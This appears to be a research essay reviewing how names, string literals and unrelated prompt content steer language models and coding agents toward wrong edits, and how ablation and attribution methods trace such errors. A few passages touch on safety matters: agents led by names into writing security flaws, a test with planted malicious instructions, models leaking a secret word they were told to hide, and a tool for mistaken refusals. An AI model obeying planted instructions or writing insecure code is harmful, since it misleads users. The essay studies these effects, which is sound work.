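Familiar names may also help models remember answers. Le and colleagues changed the programs' inputs so that the old outputs were wrong. On the competition solutions, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names but only twice with misleading ones. Some of its success on the original code therefore came from memory, and renaming removed that help. Lam and colleagues had found that replacing names with placeholders lowered models' scores by 8.2 points on LeetCode solutions, whose functions had meaningful names, but by only 2.4 points on synthetic functions already named `f`. Either memory or a real use of the names could explain that difference.

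More recent models vary a lot in how much irrelevant names affect them. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, replaced the names in short programs with common but irrelevant ones and asked models to predict the output. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to about 76%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 99% to 98%. However, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell to about 80% when only the inputs changed, so its problem was probably not specific to names.

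Coding agents also do worse in renamed projects. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) consistently renamed files, functions and classes in the SWE-bench Verified projects, for example changing `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`. The share of issues resolved fell by 7.4 points for GPT 5.1, 6.4 for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.0 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and the agents took 33% to 112% more actions. In one case, where the code was renamed and also altered in other ways, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

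Much of this effect may come from making well-known projects unfamiliar to the model. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 17.3% of 110 issues newer than the model, both before and after the researchers renamed and rearranged the code. That is only about 19 issues, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

The best evidence that names steer coding agents toward the specific errors those names suggest comes from a security study. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, all running a 27-billion-parameter open model. When names suggested a particular security flaw, the agents wrote that flaw in 31% of trials on average, compared with 12% for random names and 7% for neutral ones.

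### Are people any better?

Programmers rely on names too. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) describe names as "beacons", familiar features that let an experienced reader guess a program's purpose before studying each line. They asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the outputs of short Python and JavaScript functions. The students got 40.5% right with the original variable names, 38.7% with placeholders and 38.0% with misleading names. They averaged 140 seconds per question on the original code and about a minute more on the altered versions. They seem to have coped with bad names partly by reading more slowly.

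The study probably understates how much good names help. Even in the original condition, every function had the uninformative name `myFunct`.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same questions to seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Five of them scored below 25% under every condition, so they tell us little. The other two were nearly unaffected by placeholders but lost 11 to 12 points with misleading names:

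| | Original | Placeholder | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones. This is weak evidence that experts aren't misled by bad names, because these students were still undergraduates and, judging from the percentages, the 55.6% figure is based on only about 27 answers.

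A wrong answer is more dangerous when the model is confident in it. In a separate test with nine small models, the researchers measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. For the misleadingly named programs, they also measured how far the new names were in meaning from the old ones and how much of the model's uncertainty fell on names as it wrote its answer. When both measures were low, 5% of answers were wrong and unusually confident. The figure was 7% or 8% when only one was high, and 10% when both were. Overall accuracy was 32% when both were low and 21% when both were high.

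The rise to 10% comes from only 8 answers out of 80. Misleading names also didn't generally increase confidence in wrong answers. That confidence was lower with misleading names than with placeholders on 26 of 50 problems and higher on the other 24.

### A wrong name beside a correct comment

Sometimes a model describes the code correctly but still writes the wrong name. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 programs containing deliberately wrong names. In one, a force that pushed objects apart was named `attraction`. On readable code, however, the model corrected the wrong names in every test, though there were only a few tests, each run once.

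The results were very different when Guzmán Lorenzo disguised the code and asked the model to make it readable again. Wrong names persisted in all 13 baseline runs across two programs. In 15 of 17 runs on one program, the model put a wrong name in the code but correctly described the operation in a comment or the accompanying text. Telling it to check the names didn't help in any of nine runs. Asking it to write a fresh implementation helped a great deal. The wrong name `attraction` survived in one of five runs on that program, and no wrong names survived in five runs on the other.

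Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that the model may have kept the names because they were the closest thing it had to the author's original code, which is a sensible policy for restoring a document, or that it may have failed to use an ability it showed on readable code. Instructions to check the names failed, which favours the second explanation because those prompts made clear that accuracy mattered. Still, the study covers only two programs, and its sole author scored the comments knowing which names were wrong.

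### When is it right to trust a name?

Names are usually informative, so a model that ignored them would often do worse. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) cites a study in which experienced developers preferred relying on variable names to relying on comments. A model trained on ordinary code should learn to use names too. Shen and colleagues don't dispute this, but they object to models giving names too much weight when the code contradicts them.

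How much weight is too much depends partly on how well the model reads code. Suppose that names match what functions do 98% of the time, and that a model can work out what a function does from its body 99.9% of the time. If the name and the body seem to disagree, the odds that the body is the better guide are roughly

(0.999 × 0.02) / (0.001 × 0.98) ≈ 20 to 1.

But if the model reads the body correctly only 90% of the time, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the name is right. This assumes the two kinds of error are independent and ignores cases where both are wrong. So a weak model can be right to rely on names over its reading of the code, and it should rely on them less as it gets better at reading code.

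This makes the Face/Off results seem less serious. Functions in which every name comes from an unrelated program are extremely rare in practice, and a model that has never encountered one may be well adapted to the code it usually sees. Shen and colleagues describe their misleading names as a stress test, not an estimate of how often models fail in real projects.

I don't think this fully excuses the models' errors, for two reasons. First, ordinary developers choose misleading names by accident. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson in which some real variable names were worse for readers than `a`, `b` and `c`. Second, people often ask for edits because something is wrong with the code. A function that doesn't do what its name suggests is a likely candidate for a bug report, so conflicts between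 names and behaviour should be more common in editing tasks than in code in general.

A well-calibrated model would weigh a name against the other evidence it has. If it could see the function body, it would predict that `sum_prices([4, 9, 2])` returns 9, because the body determines the result. If it saw only the call, it would guess 15, with less confidence. If a user asked it to change the function, it would point out that the name doesn't match the body before relying on either.

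In a stricter sense, calibration also means that more confident answers should be right more often. The small models in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* failed this test when the misleading names were far in meaning from the originals. Their accuracy peaked at about 55% at fairly low confidence and dropped to about 33% at higher confidence.

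## How much does a word's presence in the prompt shift the output?

The renaming experiments mostly counted wrong answers, and a model can get an answer wrong for many reasons. It is more direct to measure how much a token's score changes when that token appears earlier in the prompt. Researchers have done this mainly with short factual sentences and small open models, not with code.

They measure contextual entrainment, which for a token *t* is

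entrainment of *t* = (logit of *t* with the context) − (logit of *t* without it).

In the upload example, the archive function is the context, and the invented numbers gave `"acme` an entrainment of 4.

### Four kinds of context

Niu and colleagues took facts from a dataset called LRE and asked models to complete one fact after reading something else. For the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the correct token is "orange", and the four kinds of context look like this:

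| Kind | Context placed before the question | Distracting token |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The researchers tested GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B with and without instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests. The distracting token's logit rose in all five models. The table shows averages over 15 types of fact for Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning. Each arrow goes from the value without context to the value with it.

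| Context | Distractor's logit | Distractor's probability | Correct token's logit | Correct token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.5% → 3% | 16.72 → 17.47 | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 16.68 → 15.45 | 38% → 35% |
| Random | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 16.69 → 15.52 | 38% → 34% |

Niu and colleagues report that distracting tokens, usually very improbable at first, can become 10 to 100 times as probable. The averages for irrelevant and random contexts fall in that range for all five models. With related contexts, the rise was about four- to sevenfold, but those tokens were much more probable to begin with and ended up far more probable than the others. `"acme-archive"` is more like a related distractor than a random one, since it is a bucket name and the model has to write a bucket name.

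Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a rise in one logit matters only relative to the others. The logit margin, which is the correct token's logit minus the distractor's, measures this relative change. With a random word in front, the distractor's logit rose by 4.0 and the correct token's fell by 1.2, so the margin shrank by 5.2, from 13.5 to 8.3.

False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. When the model was asked for Greece's continent, "Japan is in Africa" shifted the output toward "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" shifted it toward "Asia". Neither sentence mentions Greece, so the prompt didn't conflict with what the model had learned about Greece in training.

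Related contexts often made the correct token more likely too. For questions about a country's language, they raised the correct token's average probability from 23% to 56%. Irrelevant sentences raised it just as much, while random words lowered it to 18%. In cases like the Argentina example, the added sentence may therefore not need to be about languages to help. Any plain statement of fact may make a literal answer more likely than "the language of love".

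### When does a boost change the answer?

If a rival's logit stays put, a boost of 1.97 multiplies a token's odds against it by *e* to the power 1.97, or about 7. Whether that changes the answer depends on how far ahead the correct token was:

| Correct token's margin before | Odds in its favour before | Margin after | Odds in its favour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | −0.97 | 1 to 2.6 |
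| 3 | 20 to 1 | 1.03 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 8.03 | 3,100 to 1 |

With a starting margin of 1, the distractor overtakes the correct token. With a margin of 3, a model that always writes the most probable token still writes the correct one. But many systems pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and if these were the only two candidates, the chance of writing the distractor would rise from about 5% to 26%. With a margin of 10, the boost makes no practical difference.

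Most of Niu and colleagues' averages look like the last case. On questions about capital cities, a sentence about another country's capital moved the distracting token from about 1,757th place to 37th on average, but the correct token still came first. For some other facts, the correct token's margin over the distracting token was much smaller. When the model had to say which constellation a star belongs to, a sentence about another star cut the average margin from 5.74 to 0.90, which reduced the odds in favor of the correct token from about 310 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1.

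With a random word in front, the average margin of 8.3 corresponds to odds of about 4,100 to 1, but the average probabilities, 34% and 0.35%, differ by a factor of only about 100. The most likely reason is that a few prompts gave the distractor a substantial probability while the rest gave it almost none.

If the same holds for code, a request that names `settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET` should usually give it a large enough lead that the model still writes it, even with the archive function in the prompt. When the model completes `bucket=` without such a request, a boost of 2 or 4 logits could easily determine which name it writes.

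### Does the boost grow with model size?

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements on seven Cerebras-GPT models (111 million to 13 billion parameters) and six Pythia models (410 million to 12 billion). They fitted a power law, E(N) = a·N^b, where E is the distractor's entrainment and N is the number of parameters. A positive b means entrainment grows with model size.

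| Context | Entrainment at 111M | Entrainment at 13B | Exponent, Cerebras-GPT | Exponent, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 | +0.156 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 | +0.078 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 | −0.089 |
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 | −0.258 |

According to the Cerebras-GPT fits, making a model ten times as large raises the boost for a random word to about 1.65 times its previous size and lowers the boost for the token from a false statement to about 0.47 times. None of the four 95% confidence intervals includes zero.

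Unlike Niu and colleagues' false statements, the ones here directly contradict the answer, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital. So the falling numbers mostly show that larger models rely less on misinformation. At 111 million parameters, a false statement turned odds of 2.6 to 1 for the correct token into about 250 to 1 against it. At 13 billion, the odds for the correct token were about 8 to 1 without the false statement and 2.8 to 1 with it. This was the only size in the Cerebras-GPT family at which the correct token stayed ahead on average.

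The largest model boosted a random word in the prompt more than the smallest did, but it was less likely to write that word instead of the correct answer. The correct token's average logit margin over the random word was 5.54 in the smallest model and 8.24 in the largest, or odds of roughly 250 to 1 and 3,800 to 1. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens, which is true of how much the models boost the random word but not of how often they would choose it over the correct answer.

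They suggest that larger models are better both at reproducing whatever is in the context and at filtering out content that conflicts with what they have learned. A random word doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned, so there is nothing to filter. This explanation fits the pattern, but they measured only outputs and didn't look for either ability inside the models.

Extending these curves to frontier models would be a mistake. The boost from a random word was already flattening, rising only from 1.76 to 1.97 logits between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, yet the fitted exponent predicts about 5 logits at a trillion. The boost from false statements barely fell over the same range, from 2.46 to 2.30. Training also seems to matter about as much as size. A random word cut the margin by 4.1 in Niu and colleagues' test of Llama 2 7B and by 2.2 in the Cerebras-GPT model of nearly the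 same size, although the two studies used somewhat different questions. Frontier models have had far more training than any of these, including training to follow instructions, and often reason before they answer.

### Entrainment of whole sentences

A wrong edit is usually longer than one token. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured the effect on complete sentences in 26 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They put "Paris is part of France." before "Which country is Tokyo in?" and calculated how probable the sentence about Paris was as the reply. They measured the effect as the reply's average log-probability per token with the sentence in the prompt, minus the average without it.

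For Llama-3.1-8B the average rise was 2.11, so a typical token in the sentence became about 8 times as probable. A six-token sentence would then be about 300,000 times as probable, though it may still be very unlikely.

This measure probably mixes a general boost to words in the context with the effect of induction heads, which promote the next token of a repeated sequence. When the model scores the third token of the sentence, it has already been given the first two in the same order as in the prompt, so induction heads would promote the third even without a general boost. They would also help a model finish `"acme-archive"` after its first token.

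Liu and Chu found that sentence-level entrainment fell slightly with model size for opinions and true factual statements, but rose slightly for false ones. In a test with opinion statements, it fell from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the 32-billion one. The rise for false statements is the opposite of what Kukreja and colleagues found for single tokens. Liu and Chu used newer models and a different measure, and either could explain the disagreement.

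Six models also answered freely, and each reply was checked for the right answer. The true statements were about a different subject from the question, while the false ones were about the same subject.

| Model | No context | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
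| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

The true statements are the better guide to distraction, and they lowered the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models by only 6 to 7 points and didn't lower Mistral's at all. The untuned models did much worse, but they were not trained to answer questions, and some may have kept writing statements like the one in the prompt. Another result suggests that distraction doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. When Liu and Chu put the tuned Gemma model's own answer before the question, its accuracy fell to 53.2%, even though most of those answers were right.

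### Association without copying

A word in the prompt can also make the model more likely to write related words that the prompt doesn't contain. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B was given a prompt stating that the capital of Germany is Moscow, and then had to name the capital of Nigeria. The correct token ranked first, Berlin second and Moscow fourth, even though Berlin wasn't in the prompt.

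Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this influence semantic leakage. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". They wrote 109 prompts that each contained a concept, such as yellow, and compared each output with one from a prompt that left the concept out. Their Leak-Rate is the percentage of pairs in which the output from the prompt with the concept is closer in meaning to that concept, with ties counting as half. A model that ignored the concept would score 50%. Thirteen GPT and Llama models scored between 61% and 86%, depending on the model and the software used to judge similarity.

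GPT-4o scored 77% on one measure, but that isn't the share of its outputs that leaked. That share would be about 54% if the leaked outputs always came out closer to the concept and the rest split evenly.

Instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than untuned ones, whereas in Liu and Chu's test they were less easily distracted. The difference may lie in the tasks, since Liu and Chu's questions have right answers, which instruction tuning helps a model give. "He works as a" is open-ended, and Gonen and colleagues suspect that tuning rewards specific, colourful replies over generic ones. "Yellow" isn't strictly a distractor here, because the prompt has no correct answer for it to move the model away from.

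A detail about a person might reasonably be relevant to that person's job, so Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested prompts that give the detail to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". The detail still leaked into the output of all nine models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters). In four of them, it leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

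In a related experiment, models predicted the likely gender of someone who had, for example, either shopped at a cosmetics store or only walked past one. Across four untuned models, places and activities with a gender stereotype shifted the log-odds of "she" against "he" towards the stereotype by 0.81 when the person engaged with them. The shift was still 0.66, enough to nearly double the odds, when the person was only near them.

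This is the closest parallel in ordinary text to an unrelated function in the same file. But the prompts are only a sentence or two long, and a reader would expect every detail in such a short text to matter. The archive function may be a few lines out of several hundred, so its influence could be much weaker.

### Is it leakage or just repetition?

The Leak-Rate doesn't distinguish between repeating a word from the prompt and writing something related to it. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, found both in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The 3-billion model had the highest score on several tests, mostly because it repeated the prompt. For example, after a sentence about a cake with "tangerine orange" icing, it made the candles tangerine orange too.

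When the prompt named a colour and the answer also had to be a colour, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 84% and the 7-billion-parameter model 58%. When the answer had to be something other than a colour, so repeating the one in the prompt would be wrong, the smaller model scored 70% and the larger one 88%. The smaller model's lead in the first case also held on another similarity measure, but the larger model's lead in the second case did not.

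The smallest model usually leaked least, apparently because its output depended little on the first sentence. It went on to mention a tree in the yard whether the house was charcoal black, emerald green, chestnut brown or coral orange. The 7-billion-parameter model followed the black house with a ghostly figure and the brown one with a squirrel.

The similarity software is itself biased toward shared words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of texts that express the same meaning in different words with pairs that share words but differ in meaning. Inside Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, the pairs with shared words often had closer representations than the paraphrases, even in the later layers. Models built to compare meanings did better but still made mistakes when only an attribute or a relation had changed.

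They also tested BERTScore, one of the measures behind the Leak-Rate. In 64% of cases, it scored a text that reused a good summary's wording, but wasn't a summary, at least as high as the real summary. Some of the reported leakage may therefore be ordinary copying. Copying can't explain all of it, because people who judged a sample of Gonen and colleagues' outputs still gave the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model a Leak-Rate of 67%, compared with 71–77% from the software.

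### Leakage when the word itself never appears

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. They then showed the same model two stories and asked it to choose the one written with a particular secret word. No story contained its secret word, which ruled out literal copying. Choosing at random would be right half the time.

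| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% |

When the secret word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The two scores below 50% are also statistically significant, which suggests those models steered away from the secret.

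The leakage occurred even without the instruction to keep the word secret. When Holtzman and West told the models only "Your word is" followed by the word, Opus's stories were just as easy to identify, and those of four other models, including GPT-5.4, became almost perfectly identifiable. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. When they told it to avoid a concept, it avoided the word, but its output stayed closer to the concept than when they didn't mention it.

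Larger models leaked more in Holtzman and West's test. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while the 70-billion-parameter model reached 84%. However, if each model judged its own stories, as in the main test, the small models may have shown no leakage only because they were bad at guessing.

How much a secret leaked depended heavily on the kind of text. Secrets didn't leak into short jokes at all, partly because the models kept telling the same ones. Opus told one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. In five-paragraph essays, which were nearly as long as the stories, only Llama 4 leaked clearly. A secret seems to influence the output mainly where the model has many acceptable ways to continue.

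### Copying and association in the upload function

In the upload function, copying would produce `bucket="acme-archive"`. Association might produce `bucket=settings.ARCHIVE_BUCKET`, a name that appears nowhere in the file but fits its mentions of archives. If that setting doesn't exist, the program stops with an error as soon as Python runs the function definition. If it does, uploads go to the archive, as they would with the copied string, but a programmer who searches the code for `acme-archive` won't find the mistake.

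Swapping the literal for `"blue-ledger"` would detect copying but could miss association. The model might still write `settings.ARCHIVE_BUCKET` because the function is called `archive_reports`. To remove the association, we would have to rename the function too.

When the user has named the value, a model has little chance to make either error. Association should matter more when the user leaves something open, such as the name of a new helper function or the sample data for a test. A function name that sounds like archiving, for example, might be slightly odd but not wrong.

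## How can a test show that one string or name caused a wrong edit?

Suppose a model has written `bucket="acme-archive"`, and we suspect the literal in `archive_reports` caused it. We can check with an input ablation, removing or replacing part of the prompt and measuring how the output changes. We keep the user's request and the `save_upload` function the same, since changing them could change the right answer.

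Five altered prompts are worth comparing with the original:

1. Delete the whole `archive_reports` function.
2. Delete only the literal, which leaves `client.copy_all("reports", )`.
3. Swap the literal for another plausible bucket name, `"blue-ledger"`.
4. Swap it for a string with the same number of tokens that doesn't look like a bucket name, such as `"some-text-01"`.
5. Move it, either by putting the function at the other end of the file or by assigning the string to a constant, `ARCHIVE = "acme-archive"`, at the top.

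If the error disappears when we delete the function, something about the function mattered. That could be the literal, the function's name, the way it calls `client`, or the extra length. Deleting only the literal narrows this down but leaves an incomplete call, which the model may react to instead.

Our basic test for a distractor, swapping the literal for `"blue-ledger"`, is more informative because it predicts a specific new error. An output that changes to match the new string is the strongest sign that the literal's content matters. Answers that moved towards the donor program were the best evidence in the renaming experiments for the same reason.

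If the swap doesn't change the edit, the model could have learned a common literal such as `"localhost"` in training, but it probably got a private bucket name from somewhere else in the prompt. If the model now writes `settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET`, the original string may have influenced the edit in a way that `"blue-ledger"` doesn't, perhaps because it shares a word with `archive_reports`. The model may also have been so close to choosing either edit that any small change to the prompt would have changed the result.

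The neutral string tests whether the model copies only strings that look like bucket names. If it copies `"some-text-01"` as a bucket, it is probably filling the gap with whatever string sits in a similar place. If it copies only strings that look like bucket names, the resemblance is part of the cause. Moving the literal tests whether its position matters. With the constant at the top, the model might write `bucket=ARCHIVE`, which still uses the wrong bucket, so we should judge edits by what they do and not only by their text.

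These tests can show which part of the prompt mattered, but not which part of the model copied it. Researchers switch off attention heads to find that out.

### Scoring a string of several tokens

A change to the prompt can weaken a distractor without changing what the model writes. If we can read the model's token probabilities, we can measure this by scoring the wrong answer and the right one under each prompt. The probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the log-probabilities add up:

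log P(string) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + …

Here is an invented case in which each answer has three tokens:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"acme-archive"` | 0.50, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.466 | −0.76 |
| `settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET` | 0.30, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.282 | −1.26 |

The log-odds of the wrong answer against the right one are −0.76 − (−1.26) = +0.5. If these were the only two candidates, the model would write the wrong one 62% of the time. Suppose deleting the archive function lowers the log-odds to −2.0, again an invented number. The wrong answer's probability then falls to 12%, and its odds fall to about a twelfth of what they were.

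The function clearly mattered, but the remaining 12% probably comes from a second copy of the bucket's name in the prompt, perhaps in a test that the developer recently viewed. A model that has never seen the name should give it almost no probability.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, use the same kind of sum to score a fixed sentence as they change the prompt. Longer strings tend to have lower totals, so comparing one string across prompts is safer than comparing a long string with a short one. Scoring a fixed string also misses the same mistake written another way, such as `'acme-archive'` in single quotes, so it helps to also let the model write freely and count the wrong edits.

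### Deleting tokens while the prediction stays the same

In *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code*, Rabin, Hussain and colleagues (2023) used delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt devised to find the part of an input that makes a program fail. The method splits the input into chunks, deletes one, and checks whether the failure still occurs. If it does, the search continues from the shorter input. If no chunk can be deleted without losing the failure, the method tries smaller chunks. The search ends when deleting any remaining piece would make the failure disappear.

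Rabin and colleagues replaced "the program still fails" with "the model still makes the same prediction". They counted deleted tokens as distractors if the deletion left the prediction unchanged but moved its probability by at least 0.1. They tested seven models, all small and long obsolete, on random samples of 1,000 programs. The table shows the share of programs in which at least one deletion had this effect.

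| Task | Model | Deletion raised confidence | Deletion lowered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting vulnerabilities | RNN | 42.1% | 43.5% |
| Detecting vulnerabilities | CNN | 32.2% | 54.0% |
| Naming a method | Code2Vec | 46.2% | 64.1% |
| Naming a method | Code2Seq | 44.9% | 72.7% |
| Repairing a misused variable | RNN | 85.0% | 93.5% |
| Repairing a misused variable | Transformer | 79.8% | 95.3% |
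| Searching for code | CodeBERT | 28.5% | 34.4% |

This sense of "distractor" covers much more than material that moves a model away from the correct answer. It also includes tokens whose removal lowers the model's confidence, many of which were presumably helping. Deleting `throw` and `new` from one method lowered the probability of Code2Seq's predicted name from 0.86 to 0.75. In another example, deleting the variable `otherCast` and a dot raised the probability from 0.32 to 0.44.

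The second kind is closer to distraction, but the prediction that gained confidence may have been wrong. The method also can't find a token that changed the answer, because it keeps only deletions that leave the prediction unchanged.

Repairing a misused variable is the task most like a code edit. The model has to find where the programmer used the wrong variable and choose the right one. This task also has the highest figures in the table, with average changes of 0.22 to 0.24 in either direction. However, the researchers had to keep every occurrence of every variable, since any of them could be the error or the repair. The test therefore can't show whether a variable's name distracts the model. They deleted only other tokens, such as `if`, `return`, digits, operators and line breaks. Removing those often leaves broken code, which could explain some of the change.

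Researchers have since used delta debugging with language models. *DDOR* (2026) isolates the fragment of a prompt that triggers a mistaken refusal, and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shrinks the set of worked examples in a prompt.

To test a wrong edit, we would keep the request and the target function and delete as much of the rest of the prompt as possible while the model still writes `"acme-archive"`. This leaves a small prompt that reproduces the error, but it may not include everything that can cause it. For example, if the string appears twice, we may delete one copy and keep the other.

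### Many random deletions and a fitted model

The simplest systematic ablation, called leave-one-out, deletes each part of the prompt in turn. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score of part *i* as

score of *i* = log P(response | full prompt) − log P(response | prompt without *i*).

Each part needs its own model call, so scoring a 4,500-token file token by token would take 4,500 calls.

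ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced, needs far fewer because it deletes many parts at once. It keeps or drops each part at random, with equal chances, and calculates how probable the original response is under the shortened prompt. After repeating this, usually 32 times or more, it converts the probabilities to log-odds and fits a linear model:

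log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here *v* is 1 for a part that stayed and 0 for one that didn't, and *w* is the part's score. The fitting method, lasso, pushes most scores to zero, because a response usually depends on only a few parts. The number of calls needed depends mainly on how many parts matter and grows only slowly with prompt length. In one example, 32 calls were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

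To see how this works, suppose the second copy of `"acme-archive"` is indeed in a test. The log-odds of the wrong answer against the right one, again invented, are:

| Archive function | Test | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | +0.5 |
| Deleted | Kept | −2.0 |
| Kept | Deleted | 0.0 |
| Deleted | Deleted | −8.0 |

Leave-one-out compares the full prompt with the two single deletions. It gives the function a score of 2.5 and the test only 0.5, so the test looks almost harmless. An ordinary linear fit to all four rows gives 5.25 and 3.25. The test's 3.25 is the average of its effect with the function present (0.5) and without it (6.0), so the fit shows that the test matters too.

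The fit is still not very good. It predicts about +1.9 for the full prompt instead of +0.5, and its other three predictions are off by the same amount, because the effects of the two copies don't simply add up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few ablations to check whether the fitted model predicts them. If it doesn't, we shouldn't trust its scores.

ContextCite was tested mainly on question answering and summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 model calls, it found influential sentences at least as well as the alternatives tested, including leave-one-out and average attention. Another test planted malicious instructions in the context, so the cause was known. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and attack type.

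Its predictions were less accurate when the parts were single words. The researchers suggest that a response may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. To find a single literal, it is therefore probably better to score whole functions or lines first, then test the literals in the highest-scoring ones with swaps.

Some newer methods look for combinations of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Word-by-word methods credit "never" and "fails" separately for the positive tone, although the tone comes from the two words together. In code, the name `archive_reports` and the literal might similarly mislead a model only when both are present. SPEX can need tens of thousands of model calls. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to about a tenth by fitting decision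 trees to the results.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method meant to reduce the computation that attribution requires. AT2 runs random ablations on a set of training examples to learn how much weight to give each attention head. For a new prompt, it uses only the attention weights to estimate the effect of deleting each part. It performed about as well as methods that run many new ablations.

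Liaw and colleagues prove that the number of model calls needed to estimate every leave-one-out score in a prompt can depend on the desired accuracy and not on the prompt's length. The proof assumes that the effects of deleting parts in combination shrink quickly as the combinations get larger. Their only experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model and a prompt with 12 passages, 11 of them irrelevant. They acknowledge that deleting each passage in turn may be faster for such a short prompt.

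### When a deletion changes more than the string

Deleting a literal can damage the code around it. Python accepts the trailing comma in `client.copy_all("reports", )`, but the call now lacks an argument, and some other languages would reject the comma. Deleting the whole function avoids this problem but shortens the prompt and shifts everything after it. The fault-finding experiment with dead code showed that position alone can affect a model's answers.

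A deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John. Similarly, deleting an assignment in code can make a later line use an older value of the same variable.

Replacing a string is usually safer than deleting it, because a replacement with the same number of tokens keeps the length and positions constant. Running the project's tests on the altered file can catch accidental damage. SPEX and ProxySPEX replace words with a marker for missing text, but such a marker would look odd in a source file and could affect the edit. Liaw and colleagues block every attention head from attending to the tokens being tested, while all other tokens keep their positions. This method is cleaner, but it requires access to the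 model's internals.

It also helps to make an equally large change somewhere irrelevant, as a control. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) covered parts of long documents with grey boxes and asked models questions about the documents. Covering random lines with the same total area changed 4% to 10% of the answers that had been correct. Changing the suspect string or name should have a clearly larger effect than the control.

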